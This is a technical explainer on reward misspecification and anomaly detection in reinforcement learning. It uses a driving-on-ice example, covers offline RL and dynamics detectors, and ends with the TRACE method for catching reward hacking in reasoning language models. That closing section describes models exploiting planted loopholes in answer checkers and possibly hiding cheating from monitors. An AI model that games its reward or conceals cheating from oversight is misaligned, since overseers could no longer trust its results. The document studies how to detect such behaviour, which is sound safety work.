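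Friction on real ice varies, but the gap between the additive prediction and the formula appears whatever the exact values. Liikenneturva's *Stopping Distance*, a Finnish road-safety calculator, uses decelerations of 9 m/s² on dry roads and 1.5 m/s² on ice, a ratio of six. *Multipliers for Various Surfaces May Surprise You* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022) gives a ratio of nine. With the Finnish figures, adding the separate effects of speed and ice predicts 54 m of braking at 90 km/h on ice, while the formula gives 208 m.

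### A reward that adds its terms

Suppose the intended reward for a moment of driving is one point per km/h of speed, minus one point per metre of stopping distance. The designer instead writes a reward that adds a constant of 25, a speed term worth 0 points at 30 km/h and 19 at 90, and a road term worth 0 on a dry road and −30 on ice.

| Moment | Intended reward | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
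| 30 km/h, dry | 25 | 25 |
| 90 km/h, dry | 44 | 44 |
| 30 km/h, icy | −5 | −5 |
| 90 km/h, icy | −229 | 14 |

The designer tests high speed on a dry motorway, and tests ice only in a town with a 30 km/h limit. All three tested values are correct. When the motorway freezes, the designed reward gives 14 points for driving at 90 km/h and −5 for driving at 30, so the agent drives at 90.

A larger penalty for ice, such as −1,000, might make the agent choose another route, but it would not make the agent slow down on the ice. The road term is the same at both speeds, so it cancels when the agent compares them, and the speed with the higher reward on a dry road has the higher reward on every surface.

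Multiplying a speed term by a positive road factor doesn't help either, because the factor changes the size of the advantage of going fast but not its sign. Subtracting the logarithm of stopping distance from the benefit of speed also leaves the best speed the same on every surface, because the logarithm is a sum of a speed term and a friction term, so the reward is still additive. The reward needs the benefit of speed plus an interaction term, which depends on speed and surface together.

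An additive reward has the same weakness as a monitor that checks features one at a time. Any formula that adds a speed term and a surface term gives the same total reward to the two driving logs with identical totals, even though one has 2 fast moments on ice and the other has 190.

### How published driving rewards are built

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and itemised the rewards in ten of them. Nine of these rewards add up separate terms while the car is driving, such as speed, a penalty for sharp steering and a penalty for collisions. The tenth, for a racing game, multiplies speed by a measure of how well the car follows the track. A few of the sums contain interactions inside a term. One penalises a collision in proportion to the square of the speed plus a constant,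 and another sets the target speed according to traffic lights and obstacles. None of the ten has a term for the road surface.

Knox and colleagues observe that a linear reward could be the wrong form, for example if success means reaching the destination *and* not colliding. They also asked the researchers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning may overfit, so that the reward works where the designer tested it but has unknown effects elsewhere, as happened to the designer who tested ice only in town.

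Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many rewards use a fixed target speed, typically the speed limit, whatever the weather or traffic. None of the papers they reviewed adapted the reward to the driving context. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most studies still combine their terms in a weighted sum. For example, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums four terms, one of which rewards the car in proportion to its speed divided by 80 km/h.

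An additive reward can still be right if its terms measure outcomes. Suppose a fast trip earns 10 points more than a slow one and a crash costs 1,000. If driving fast adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a crash on a dry road and 5 points on ice, the fast trip is worth 9 points more than the slow one on a dry road and 40 points less on ice. The reward needs no term for ice, because the higher chance of a crash already lowers the value of driving fast there. However, the agent has to know that fast driving on ice causes crashes, from experience or from a transition model (one that predicts the next state from the current state and action). Many designers reward behaviour instead of outcomes, because crashes and arrivals are too rare for an agent to learn from quickly. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, with terms for behaviour such as staying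 near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes.

### Weights that depend on the context

A reward can include interactions between features if someone specifies or teaches them. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety stays the same, but distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot.

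Their method replaces each basic feature, such as distance from the stove, with a calibrated feature, which a small neural network computes from the basic feature and the whole state. When the stove is off, the network should give every distance the same value. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so it can stay simple while each feature responds to its context. The designer doesn't have to specify which parts of the state are the context.

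To train a calibrated feature, a person compares two states and says which is better with respect to that feature, or whether they are equal. For example, if the feature is the distance between a cup and a laptop, an empty cup near the laptop is better than a full one. In simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their method and a competing method the same number of these preliminary questions, 100 or 300. Their method then needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences to learn new rewards equally well.

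Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences about a robot carrying sharp utensils. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the basic ones, with little further gain between 50 and 100 questions. Six shared a general preference about how far a utensil should stay from a person, but the other six described five variations on it, so a single interaction term written by one designer would have been wrong for some of them.

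The method learns only from the pairs of states it shows people. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that random pairs can miss important regions, and that in some simulations the network failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. If no question about a car's speed included ice, the network would have to extrapolate how speed and ice combine.

*Drive My Way* (2026) uses a large language model to choose the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, as well as the preferred speed, from a description of the scene and the user's driving style. This method could handle ice that no designer had planned for, as long as the description mentions the ice and the model chooses suitable weights and speed for it.

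### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose robot met lava that neither of its sensors recognised, instead treat the written reward as evidence about the intended reward, and only for the environments the designer had in mind when writing it. Their method, Inverse Reward Design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments.

The intended reward is a weighted sum, w·φ, where φ lists the total of each feature along a route and w lists the weights. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and M the environment the designer had in mind. Let φ(v) be the feature totals that the agent would collect in M if the designer had written the weights v. The probability that w is the intended reward is then

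P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v)) dv

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. The exponential is large if the written reward produces behaviour that is good under w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate w does not become more probable just because it assigns high reward to all behaviour. β measures how reliable the designer is.

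Suppose the car can drive fast or slowly on the dry motorway, and the written reward makes it drive fast. The true weight on fast driving is either +1 or −1, equally likely beforehand. Let β be 5, and suppose half of the rewards the designer might have written would make the car drive fast. If the true weight is +1, the probability that the designer writes a reward that produces fast driving is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. If it is −1, the probability is 0.7%. The posterior probability of +1 is therefore 99.3%.

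When two candidate rewards give the same score to every possible behaviour in M, we can't use the evidence to distinguish between them. No route in the robot's training maps crossed lava, so the written reward provides no information about the weight on lava, which stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

### When the uncertainty misses the combination

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not make the following argument, which is this reference's own derivation. Let F be 1 if the car is fast and 0 if it is slow, and let I be 1 on ice and 0 on a dry road. With only these two features, the reward is

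w_F × F + w_I × I

The advantage of driving fast is w_F on a dry road and w_F on ice. The posterior is 99.3% certain that fast driving is better on a dry road, so it is also 99.3% certain that fast driving is better on ice, although the designer has never tested that. The posterior is confident because an additive reward obeys the equation

r(fast, icy) = r(fast, dry) + r(slow, icy) − r(slow, dry)

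so the three tested combinations determine the fourth.

Adding an interaction term, w_X × F × I, changes the advantage of fast driving on ice to w_F + w_X. In the designer's tests, ice occurred only where the car had to drive slowly, so F × I would have been zero under any reward the designer might have written. The weight w_X therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats w_X as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. For example, if w_X is −3, 0 or +3 with equal probability, the advantage of fast driving on ice is −2, +1 or +4, each with a probability of about a third. The posterior now includes uncertainty about the untested combination.

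An additive model, which has no interaction term, can still be uncertain about some unseen combinations. The robot's two terrain sensors always agreed in training, so the written reward could reveal only the sum of their weights for grass, not each sensor's weight. The reward is therefore uncertain for a cell that one sensor registers as grass and the other as target. If the designer had also tested each sensor separately, both weights would be known, and the additive model would be confident about the mismatch too. Testing features one at a time can therefore remove the uncertainty that would have made the agent cautious, unless the model includes an interaction term.

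One could include every possible interaction between features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible intended rewards don't have to be linear in the original features, as long as they allow Bayesian inference. But ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. If each group has its own weight, the reward for every untested combination can be highly uncertain, and the method then does little more than check whether that exact combination is new.

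A conditional test doesn't need the interaction term because it doesn't use the reward's features or weights. If the designer's tests include 500 icy moments and none is fast, the 95% upper limit on p(fast | icy) is 0.6%, so a 1% test would flag the first fast moment on ice. The test needs a record of both speed and surface, and a model that lets the distribution of speeds differ between surfaces. It also can't determine whether the advantage of fast driving on ice is −2 or +4.

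The data for this test should come from situations in which someone checked the reward, and these may differ from the situations in the agent's training data. An agent trained on icy motorways with the additive reward would have driven at 90 km/h on ice thousands of times, so that behaviour would look normal compared with its own training log.

### Is an unusual combination a sign of a wrong reward?

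Most unusual combinations are harmless. Suppose that only 2 of the 45 pairs of features interact in the intended reward, and that all pairs produce alarms equally often. Then only about 4% of alarms concern a combination that the additive reward gets wrong, so an unusual combination would be a poor indicator of reward error.

But an agent that maximises a designed reward seeks out the combinations where that reward is highest. Suppose it can bring about any one of 45 unusual combinations, and the designed reward for each is the intended reward plus an error, both drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. A combination picked at random has too high a reward half the time. The combination with the highest designed reward has a 45/46 (98%) chance of being overrated, by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, because a high total is as likely to come from a large error as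 from a good combination. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the same effect in models trained on human preferences, where optimisation pushes outputs towards whatever the learned reward overrates.

An alarm is therefore more informative when the agent's own choices caused the unusual combination, as when it drives fast on ice. The argument applies only when the designed reward is too high. If the reward is too low for a good combination, the agent avoids it and no alarm occurs.

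Rewards also fail in familiar states, where a novelty test doesn't help. Knox and colleagues used nine of the published rewards to compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. Seven gave the trip with the crash the higher total. One of these gives a car moving at 5 m/s almost 5 points every tenth of a second and subtracts only 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving makes up for the penalty. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do.

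*CaRL* (2025), a study of simpler driving rewards, reports a less dramatic case. Cars trained with a widely used reward that sums many terms slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably so that the lights would turn red before they arrived. Green lights and low speeds were both familiar on their own. A conditional test might flag the slow approach if its data came from human drivers, but not if the data came from the agent's own training.

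A designed reward can fail even when every state is known in advance. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small made-up world in which a terminal goal gives a large reward, M, but an agent that reaches it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. The designed reward also gives a little credit for an intermediate goal. Staying at the intermediate goal earns the agent M/20 on average, more than it would get by going on to the terminal goal, so it never leaves. A lack of alarms is therefore not evidence that a reward is right.

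### What can an agent do after an alarm?

The simplest response is to slow down. To keep the stopping distance at 46 m on ice, a car has to drive at 34 km/h instead of 90. But braking from 90 to 34 km/h on ice takes 273 m and 16 seconds, so an alarm raised when the car is already on the ice is late. The test is more useful when it is applied to the states the agent is about to enter. Slowing down works only because it is usually safe in a car, and other tasks may not have such an obvious fallback.

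Another response is to ask a person. In the example with three possible values of w_X, the designer could say whether fast or slow driving is better on ice. If the answer is "slow", and answers are as reliable as the written reward (β = 5), the probability that w_X is −3 rises from 33% to 99.3%. A car at 90 km/h can't wait for a reply, so this works better between trips or before deployment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which people compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the designed reward with that of a reference agent. The method then corrects the reward only for steps that the reward had wrongly rated highly.

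*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that helps the designer refine a reward before deployment. It proposes the driving situation in which the designer's answer would most reduce uncertainty about the intended reward, and the designer writes a reward that works there. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simulated car, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than rewards designed using random or crowded situations. But the program measures uncertainty only within its own set of features. If those features are all additive, it would calculate that an icy motorway offers no information that a dry one couldn't. Conditional novelty could be used to find situations like the icy motorway for the designer to check.

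The agent can also plan for the worst plausible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of candidate weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest score under any of them is highest:

route = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

where ξ is a route. In the example, fast driving on ice has an average advantage of about +1, so an agent that maximises the average drives fast. The worst case with a probability above 1% is −2, so an agent that plans for it drives slowly. Scores need a reference point, because the worst case can change when a designer merely moves the zero of a feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring from the average feature totals in training. They also found it safer to take the worst case at each step than once for the whole route, since no single candidate then had to be the worst for every kind of terrain.

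Planning for the worst candidate reward helps only if at least one candidate penalises the bad behaviour. With additive features, every candidate with a probability above 1% favours fast driving on ice, so planning for the worst of them still favours it. A conditional alarm could help by identifying which interaction term the agent should add, with a wide prior on its weight. He and Dragan show how to recompute the posterior from all the rewards written so far when a designer adds a feature.

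*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the intended one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes an agent learn less from a reward where that reward is likely to be wrong.

An agent that plans for the worst after every alarm gives up something each time, which would be wasteful if 43 of the 45 pairs are harmless. It would lose less by being cautious when the alarm occurs and then passing the case to a person. Once the person has judged the combination, it is added to the record of checked situations, and after repeated checks it becomes familiar enough to stop triggering alarms.

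## How have conditional tests been used on reinforcement learning agents?

In a table of records, a detector can judge only states. An agent also chooses actions, and each action leads to a new state, so we can ask three conditional questions about an agent.

| Question | Example for a car | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Is one feature of the state unusual given the others? | It is doing 90 km/h on ice | As soon as the car is in that state |
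| Is the action unusual given the state? | It accelerates on ice | Before the car acts |
| Is the next state unusual given the state and the action? | It brakes but hardly slows down | After the car has acted |

With a transition model, an agent can test whether a state is unusual before reaching it. If the model predicts that accelerating will put the car at 90 km/h on ice, the agent can test that predicted state before it accelerates. The agent has to act before it can test whether the next state was unusual given the previous state and action, because that test compares the model's prediction with what happened.

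### Actions that are rare in a state

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of earlier behaviour, without letting it try anything itself. This suits tasks where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Many of the methods learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

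r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed, a′ is the action the agent would now choose in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The record contains r and s′, but if it has no example of anyone taking a′ in s′, Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Suppose the record covers three of the four cases in the earlier driving example, leaving out 90 km/h on ice, and all its rewards are correct. A network that adds the effects of speed and ice would estimate 14 points for the missing case instead of −229, so the agent would drive at 90 km/h on ice. The learning algorithm would then have introduced the same error that the designer made earlier. Since 90 km/h is common in the record, only a test of p(90 km/h | icy) would flag the choice.

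*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called this extrapolation error. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes the error worse because it favours overestimates, and the target then passes the error back to earlier states. If every step added an overestimate of 1 point and γ were 0.99, the total error would grow to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't do this.

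In one surprising experiment, two agents learned to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. They trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an offline agent trained on a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon switched to actions the expert wouldn't have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

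Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), lets the agent choose only among actions likely in the current state. A conditional autoencoder, which is related to King's network and reconstructs recorded actions given the state, generates the candidates. BCQ draws n candidates, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q. With n = 1 and no adjustment it imitates the record, and with a very large n and unlimited adjustment it becomes ordinary Q-learning. In tests on four kinds of data, BCQ was the only method that always matched or beat whatever had produced the record. One of the records came from an expert whose actions the researchers had replaced with random ones 30% of the time.

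The number of candidates, n, matters a lot for rare actions. In the driving log, 2 of the 500 icy moments are fast. If the generator reproduces that frequency, 10 candidates include a fast one 4% of the time and 100 candidates include one 33% of the time. An agent that overrates fast driving on ice would choose it whenever it was a candidate, and a car chooses many times a minute.

BCQ restricts an agent to actions like those in its data to address errors in the value estimate. This restriction can also limit the damage from a wrong reward, though Fujimoto and colleagues don't discuss this. If the recorded drivers slowed down on ice, an agent that may only copy their actions will mostly slow down too, even if its designed reward favours 90 km/h. A record from an agent trained on the flawed reward wouldn't give this protection, because it would contain no examples of slowing down on ice. The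 restriction also excludes good actions that nobody tried.

### Can a random network recognise unfamiliar actions?

The agent can also keep its full choice of actions and pay a penalty for unusual ones. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, got the idea from a common trick for agents that can explore, which is to add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar situations. Offline, they subtract it. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would do almost nothing, since the recorded actions are all familiar, so they subtract it from the estimate for the next action:

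r + γ (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

where b is the novelty score of taking a′ in s′.

Random network distillation takes little compute to calculate such a score. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the recorded pairs of states and actions. The trained network should match the random one only on pairs like those in the record, so the size of the mismatch serves as b.

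Researchers disagree about how well random network distillation detects unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested it on data from a simulated two-legged walker, using random actions, recorded actions with noise added, and recorded actions shuffled among the states. The shuffled actions are pure conditional anomalies, since the states and actions all come from the recorded data and only their pairing is wrong. They concluded that random network distillation could not separate recorded pairs from the others. They instead used the reconstruction error of a conditional autoencoder, which was mostly higher for all three kinds of unfamiliar action than for recorded ones.

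Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, reran the comparison on the same data and got the opposite result. The method separated random and noisy actions from recorded ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. In the earlier team's code, the trained network had two fewer layers than the random one, which may have left it unable to match the random network's output even on familiar pairs. Nikulin and colleagues couldn't confirm this was the cause, because the earlier paper didn't list its final settings. They also left out the shuffled actions, so their comparison does not show that the method detects an ordinary action in the wrong state.

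They found a different problem. Agents trained with the simplest version of the penalty still performed poorly, because the part of the agent that picks actions learns by following the slope of the penalty downhill, and that slope is noisy if the random network receives the state and the action joined into one list. In a small example with four states, the slope pointed to the right action only from nearby actions. Nikulin and colleagues changed the random network so that the state sets a multiplier and an offset for each feature computed from the action. The slope then pointed to the right action from every starting point. A novelty score can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar actions and still give the agent little help in finding a familiar one.

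With this change, their agent averaged 85.2 on 18 sets of recorded robot movement, on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 100 is an expert's. The best method without an ensemble averaged 73.6. Three ensemble methods, one of which can need 500 value networks, averaged between 84.4 and 85.7. On a harder set of maze tasks, the agent averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for the best method without an ensemble and 83.6 for the best with one.

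Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, still consider the original score too weak to tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. They train against a set of random networks instead of one, which also gives a rough count of how often the agent has met a case. They report better results for both exploration and offline training.

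### Predicting the next state

Other detectors check how the environment responds to the agent's actions. They learn a transition model from normal operation, predict the outcome of each action, and raise an alarm if the actual outcome differs from the prediction.

Suppose a car's camera misclassifies an icy road as dry. With the Finnish figures used earlier, braking hard should reduce the speed by 3.2 km/h in a tenth of a second, but on ice it falls by only 0.5 km/h. If prediction errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, the residual is more than 5 standard deviations, so the detector detects the ice almost at once. However, this works only when the car brakes, because a car cruising at a steady speed would behave as predicted on either surface. Even if braking at 90 km/h reveals the ice, the car still needs 208 m to stop.

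Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a benchmark for detecting changes in an agent's sensors or simulated physics. They took seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running on four legs, and introduced a change at a random moment. Four of the changes affected the sensors (noise, shutdown, miscalibration and slow drift) and four affected the physics (wind from either side, gravity and the agent's own body). They avoided changes that would make the agent fall over immediately, since those are trivial to detect.

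Their best detector uses five recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier observations. Each network makes eight guesses at the next observation, and the anomaly score is the average distance between the 40 guesses and the actual observation. It detected sensor faults with an AUROC of 98% or more in six of the seven tasks, but its AUROC for changed physics was between 78% and 87%. On one task, memory raised the AUROC averaged over all the faults from 78% to 89%.

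Alarms came 3 to 7 steps after the change on average. Between 7% and 17% of normal steps raised false alarms, and Danesh and Fern say this rate must fall by orders of magnitude before such a detector is practical. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 10% means a false alarm every second. Predicting further ahead made slow sensor drift easier to find, but a detector that predicts 20 steps ahead can't check its prediction until 20 steps have passed.

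Unequal spread may again cause some of the false alarms, because the average distance between the guesses and the outcome is large wherever the guesses are scattered.

Haider and colleagues' 2023 detector, PEDM, predicts one step ahead from the state and action, using an ensemble of networks that each output a probability distribution. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) reported that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's detector on the original benchmark and beat it on a new set of changes to the physics.

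Nasvytis and colleagues then found that PEDM misses faults whose errors persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens that causes similar errors in frame after frame. Earlier benchmarks mostly added noise that was independent at each step. The researchers trained agents with independent noise and, partway through each test, switched to noise that depended on its own earlier values. Each noisy reading is normal when judged one step at a time, and only the sequence is unusual, so this is a collective anomaly. In the simplest version of the test, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

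Their own detector, DEXTER, has no transition model. It takes the last ten readings of each state feature, calculates 794 statistics from them, scores these with an isolation forest (the random-cutting method that WisCon uses) and averages the scores over the features. On the same test its AUROC was 0.89. On changes to the physics of the pole-balancing task, the better detector depended on the size of the change:

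| Pole balancing, five kinds of change | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Minor changes, average AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Severe changes, average AUROC | 0.96 | 0.62 |

After a severe change, PEDM raised an alarm within 3 steps, while DEXTER took at least 50. For all five changes, DEXTER did worse on the severe version than on the minor one, though severe changes should be easier to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

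For the alarm itself, they add up the evidence over time instead of judging each step alone:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

A_t is the anomaly score at step t, and Ā is its average during normal runs. Scores that are slightly too high at every step push the total up, while random ups and downs mostly cancel out. If the threshold is 5 and every score is 0.25 above Ā, the alarm goes off after 20 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1% of normal runs raise an alarm, which is far stricter than allowing alarms on 10% of steps.

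### Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

Prashant and colleagues separate two possible causes of an alarm about the next state. The agent may be in a state it rarely met in training, so nobody knows what normally follows, or the state may be familiar but the world now responds differently. For a car, a flooded road is an example of the first, and worn brakes of the second.

The distinction matters because the agent's own uncertainty reveals only the first kind. In a flood, different versions of the agent give widely varying estimates of future reward, which shows that the agent is uncertain. With worn brakes on an ordinary road, the estimates are similar, because every version was trained with good brakes. A transition model detects the fault as soon as the car brakes. The agent can also be uncertain after a normal transition, possibly because it is heading towards an unfamiliar state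 and its uncertainty about that state has spread back to the present one.

Prashant and colleagues train five conditional autoencoders to rebuild the next state given the current one. They leave out the action because the trained policy always takes the same action in the same state. Their score also penalises outcomes far from the expected one, so a state whose outcome is always hard to predict can raise alarms even if the agent has visited it often. They intend this, arguing that an agent can't plan reliably in such a state.

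They compared the method with PEDM, DEXTER and UBOOD, a detector based on the agent's uncertainty, in 2,000 test runs on each of four tasks. The figures are AUROCs:

| Task | Unfamiliar states: autoencoders | Unfamiliar states: UBOOD | Changed dynamics: autoencoders | Changed dynamics: PEDM | Changed dynamics: DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
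| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pole balancing | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The autoencoders had the best average on changed dynamics in every task, where the average combines altered physical settings, such as gravity, with random disturbances to the agent's actions. DEXTER was better on the disturbances in three of the four tasks but close to chance on altered settings in two. For unfamiliar states, the autoencoders clearly beat the agent's own uncertainty only on the four-legged robot. These states included examples such as a pendulum swinging at high speed, which is an extreme value of a single feature, so checking speed alone might have found many of them.

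Prashant and colleagues also claim a guaranteed detection rate, based on a conformal threshold, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. To guarantee 95% detection, the published algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors in normal running. If anomalies have errors at least as large as normal ones, at least 95% of them will exceed that threshold, but so will 95% of normal transitions. A detector that raised alarms at random on 95% of steps would satisfy the same guarantee. They acknowledge the high false alarm rate, and reduce it by raising an alarm only when the errors of all five autoencoders exceed the threshold. If the five errors were independent, 77% of normal transitions would still trigger an alarm, and by the same argument the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%. The AUROCs are better evidence for the method because they don't depend on any threshold.

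### Two numbers per feature

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked how much of this machinery is necessary. Their detector keeps DEXTER's design but replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the rest:

s × exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the other nine, and s and σ are settings. The mean responds to a lasting shift, and the similarity responds to a change in how the readings fluctuate.

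Averaging the AUROCs they published gives this comparison, where the first row covers the pole-balancing task and a robot arm that reaches for a target:

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise, 24 cases | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Arm that pushes an object, 10 changes to the physics | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Arm that reaches for a target, 5 minor changes | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
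| Arm that reaches for a target, 5 severe changes | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE did better than DEXTER in 16 of the 24 cases with correlated noise, worse in 7 and equally well in 1. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The transition model was clearly ahead only on severe changes to the reaching arm, where it did better in four of five cases.

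DEEDEE scores each feature separately, so it isn't a conditional test. It could not distinguish the two driving logs with identical totals, because a fast moment and an icy moment each look ordinary on their own. Its good results suggest that most of the faults in these benchmarks are visible in single features, as were many of the planted table anomalies, which HBOS could find by checking one column at a time. The results don't show that conditional tests are unnecessary for agents in general.

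Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks, including deliberately deceptive anomalies, and warn that averaging over many features could hide a fault in one of them. Nasvytis and colleagues say they did not test noise that is correlated across features. Neither benchmark was designed to contain a state like 90 km/h on ice, where each feature is ordinary but the combination is unusual, so neither shows how well a detector would detect such a state.

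### High reward for little reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also learn by reinforcement, and their reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer. If the checker or the question has a loophole, a model can learn to exploit it without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. A common safeguard is a second language model that reads the reasoning for signs of cheating, but the reasoning may look legitimate even when the model exploits a loophole.

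Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead look for high reward earned with little reasoning. A high reward is normal, and so is an early answer to an easy question, but a high reward for an early answer to a hard question is suspicious. Here, the amount of reasoning is the context and the reward is the behaviour.

The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of effort because the model can pad it. A method called TRACE instead cuts the reasoning off at various points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. It then calculates the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area is about 0.28. A model that has found the answer hidden in the question might earn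 0.9 at every point, for an area of 0.9. TRACE raises an alarm when the area exceeds the same model's average area before training.

To test it, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. In some mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number, and a model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign before its answer. For programming, they either included a solution in the prompt or had the checker accept any program containing the word "else".

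The researchers could then identify hacked answers by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one and seeing whether the model now failed, or by running the same answer through a checker without the loophole. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacked answers that raise an alarm. A perfect score is 1. For a model trained with answers hidden in the prompt, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on mathematics, while the language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model scored less than 0.1. When only a quarter or half of the training problems had a loophole, TRACE's score on mathematics rose above 0.8 soon after the cheating began.

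TRACE could also help find a loophole that nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues split the answers into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the disguised problem number.

The test relies on cheating being easier than solving the problem. When a short calculation replaced the hidden answer, the models still learned to use the calculation, though more slowly, and tended to write it out. The large language model that read their reasoning could then catch them, so each method can catch some cheating that the other misses.

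A model can also score high without cheating. It may easily guess a multiple-choice answer, or it may have become better at a problem and know the answer long before it stops writing. TRACE uses one threshold for all problems, so it can't adjust for this. A fuller conditional test would compare each answer with honest answers to problems of similar difficulty. TRACE also had no reasoning to cut when one small model learned to cheat without writing any.

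Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a model to hide its cheating until the end of its reasoning, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the score is useful for monitoring but should not be part of the reward.

### Do the alarms coincide with wrong rewards?

Wang and colleagues checked whether their alarms coincide with answers for which the designed reward was wrong. They mostly do, at least for loopholes the researchers planted themselves. For detectors on agents in simulated worlds, Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues instead count an alarm as correct if it comes after a planted change to the sensors, the noise or the physics. Prashant and colleagues also count alarms in unfamiliar states as correct, but they assume that the reward for each state is the same in training and in use.

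Some of these studies measure reward, but they assume that it correctly measures how well the agent is doing. In Danesh and Fern's pole-balancing task, for instance, the agent earned 500 in normal conditions and between 405 and 448 after the various changes. Under that assumption, the drop shows that the agent was doing worse, but it doesn't test whether the reward was right.

A wrong reward doesn't necessarily cause prediction errors in a transition model. If an agent with the additive driving reward trains on icy motorways, its transition model learns exactly how a car behaves at 90 km/h on ice. Every prediction is then correct and no alarm is raised, although the reward is wrong by 243 points.

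The closest experiment with an agent that moves through states is the lava experiment in Inverse Reward Design. The agent there was cautious because it was uncertain about the reward's weights, so the experiment did not test whether an alarm based on conditional novelty would have flagged the same squares.
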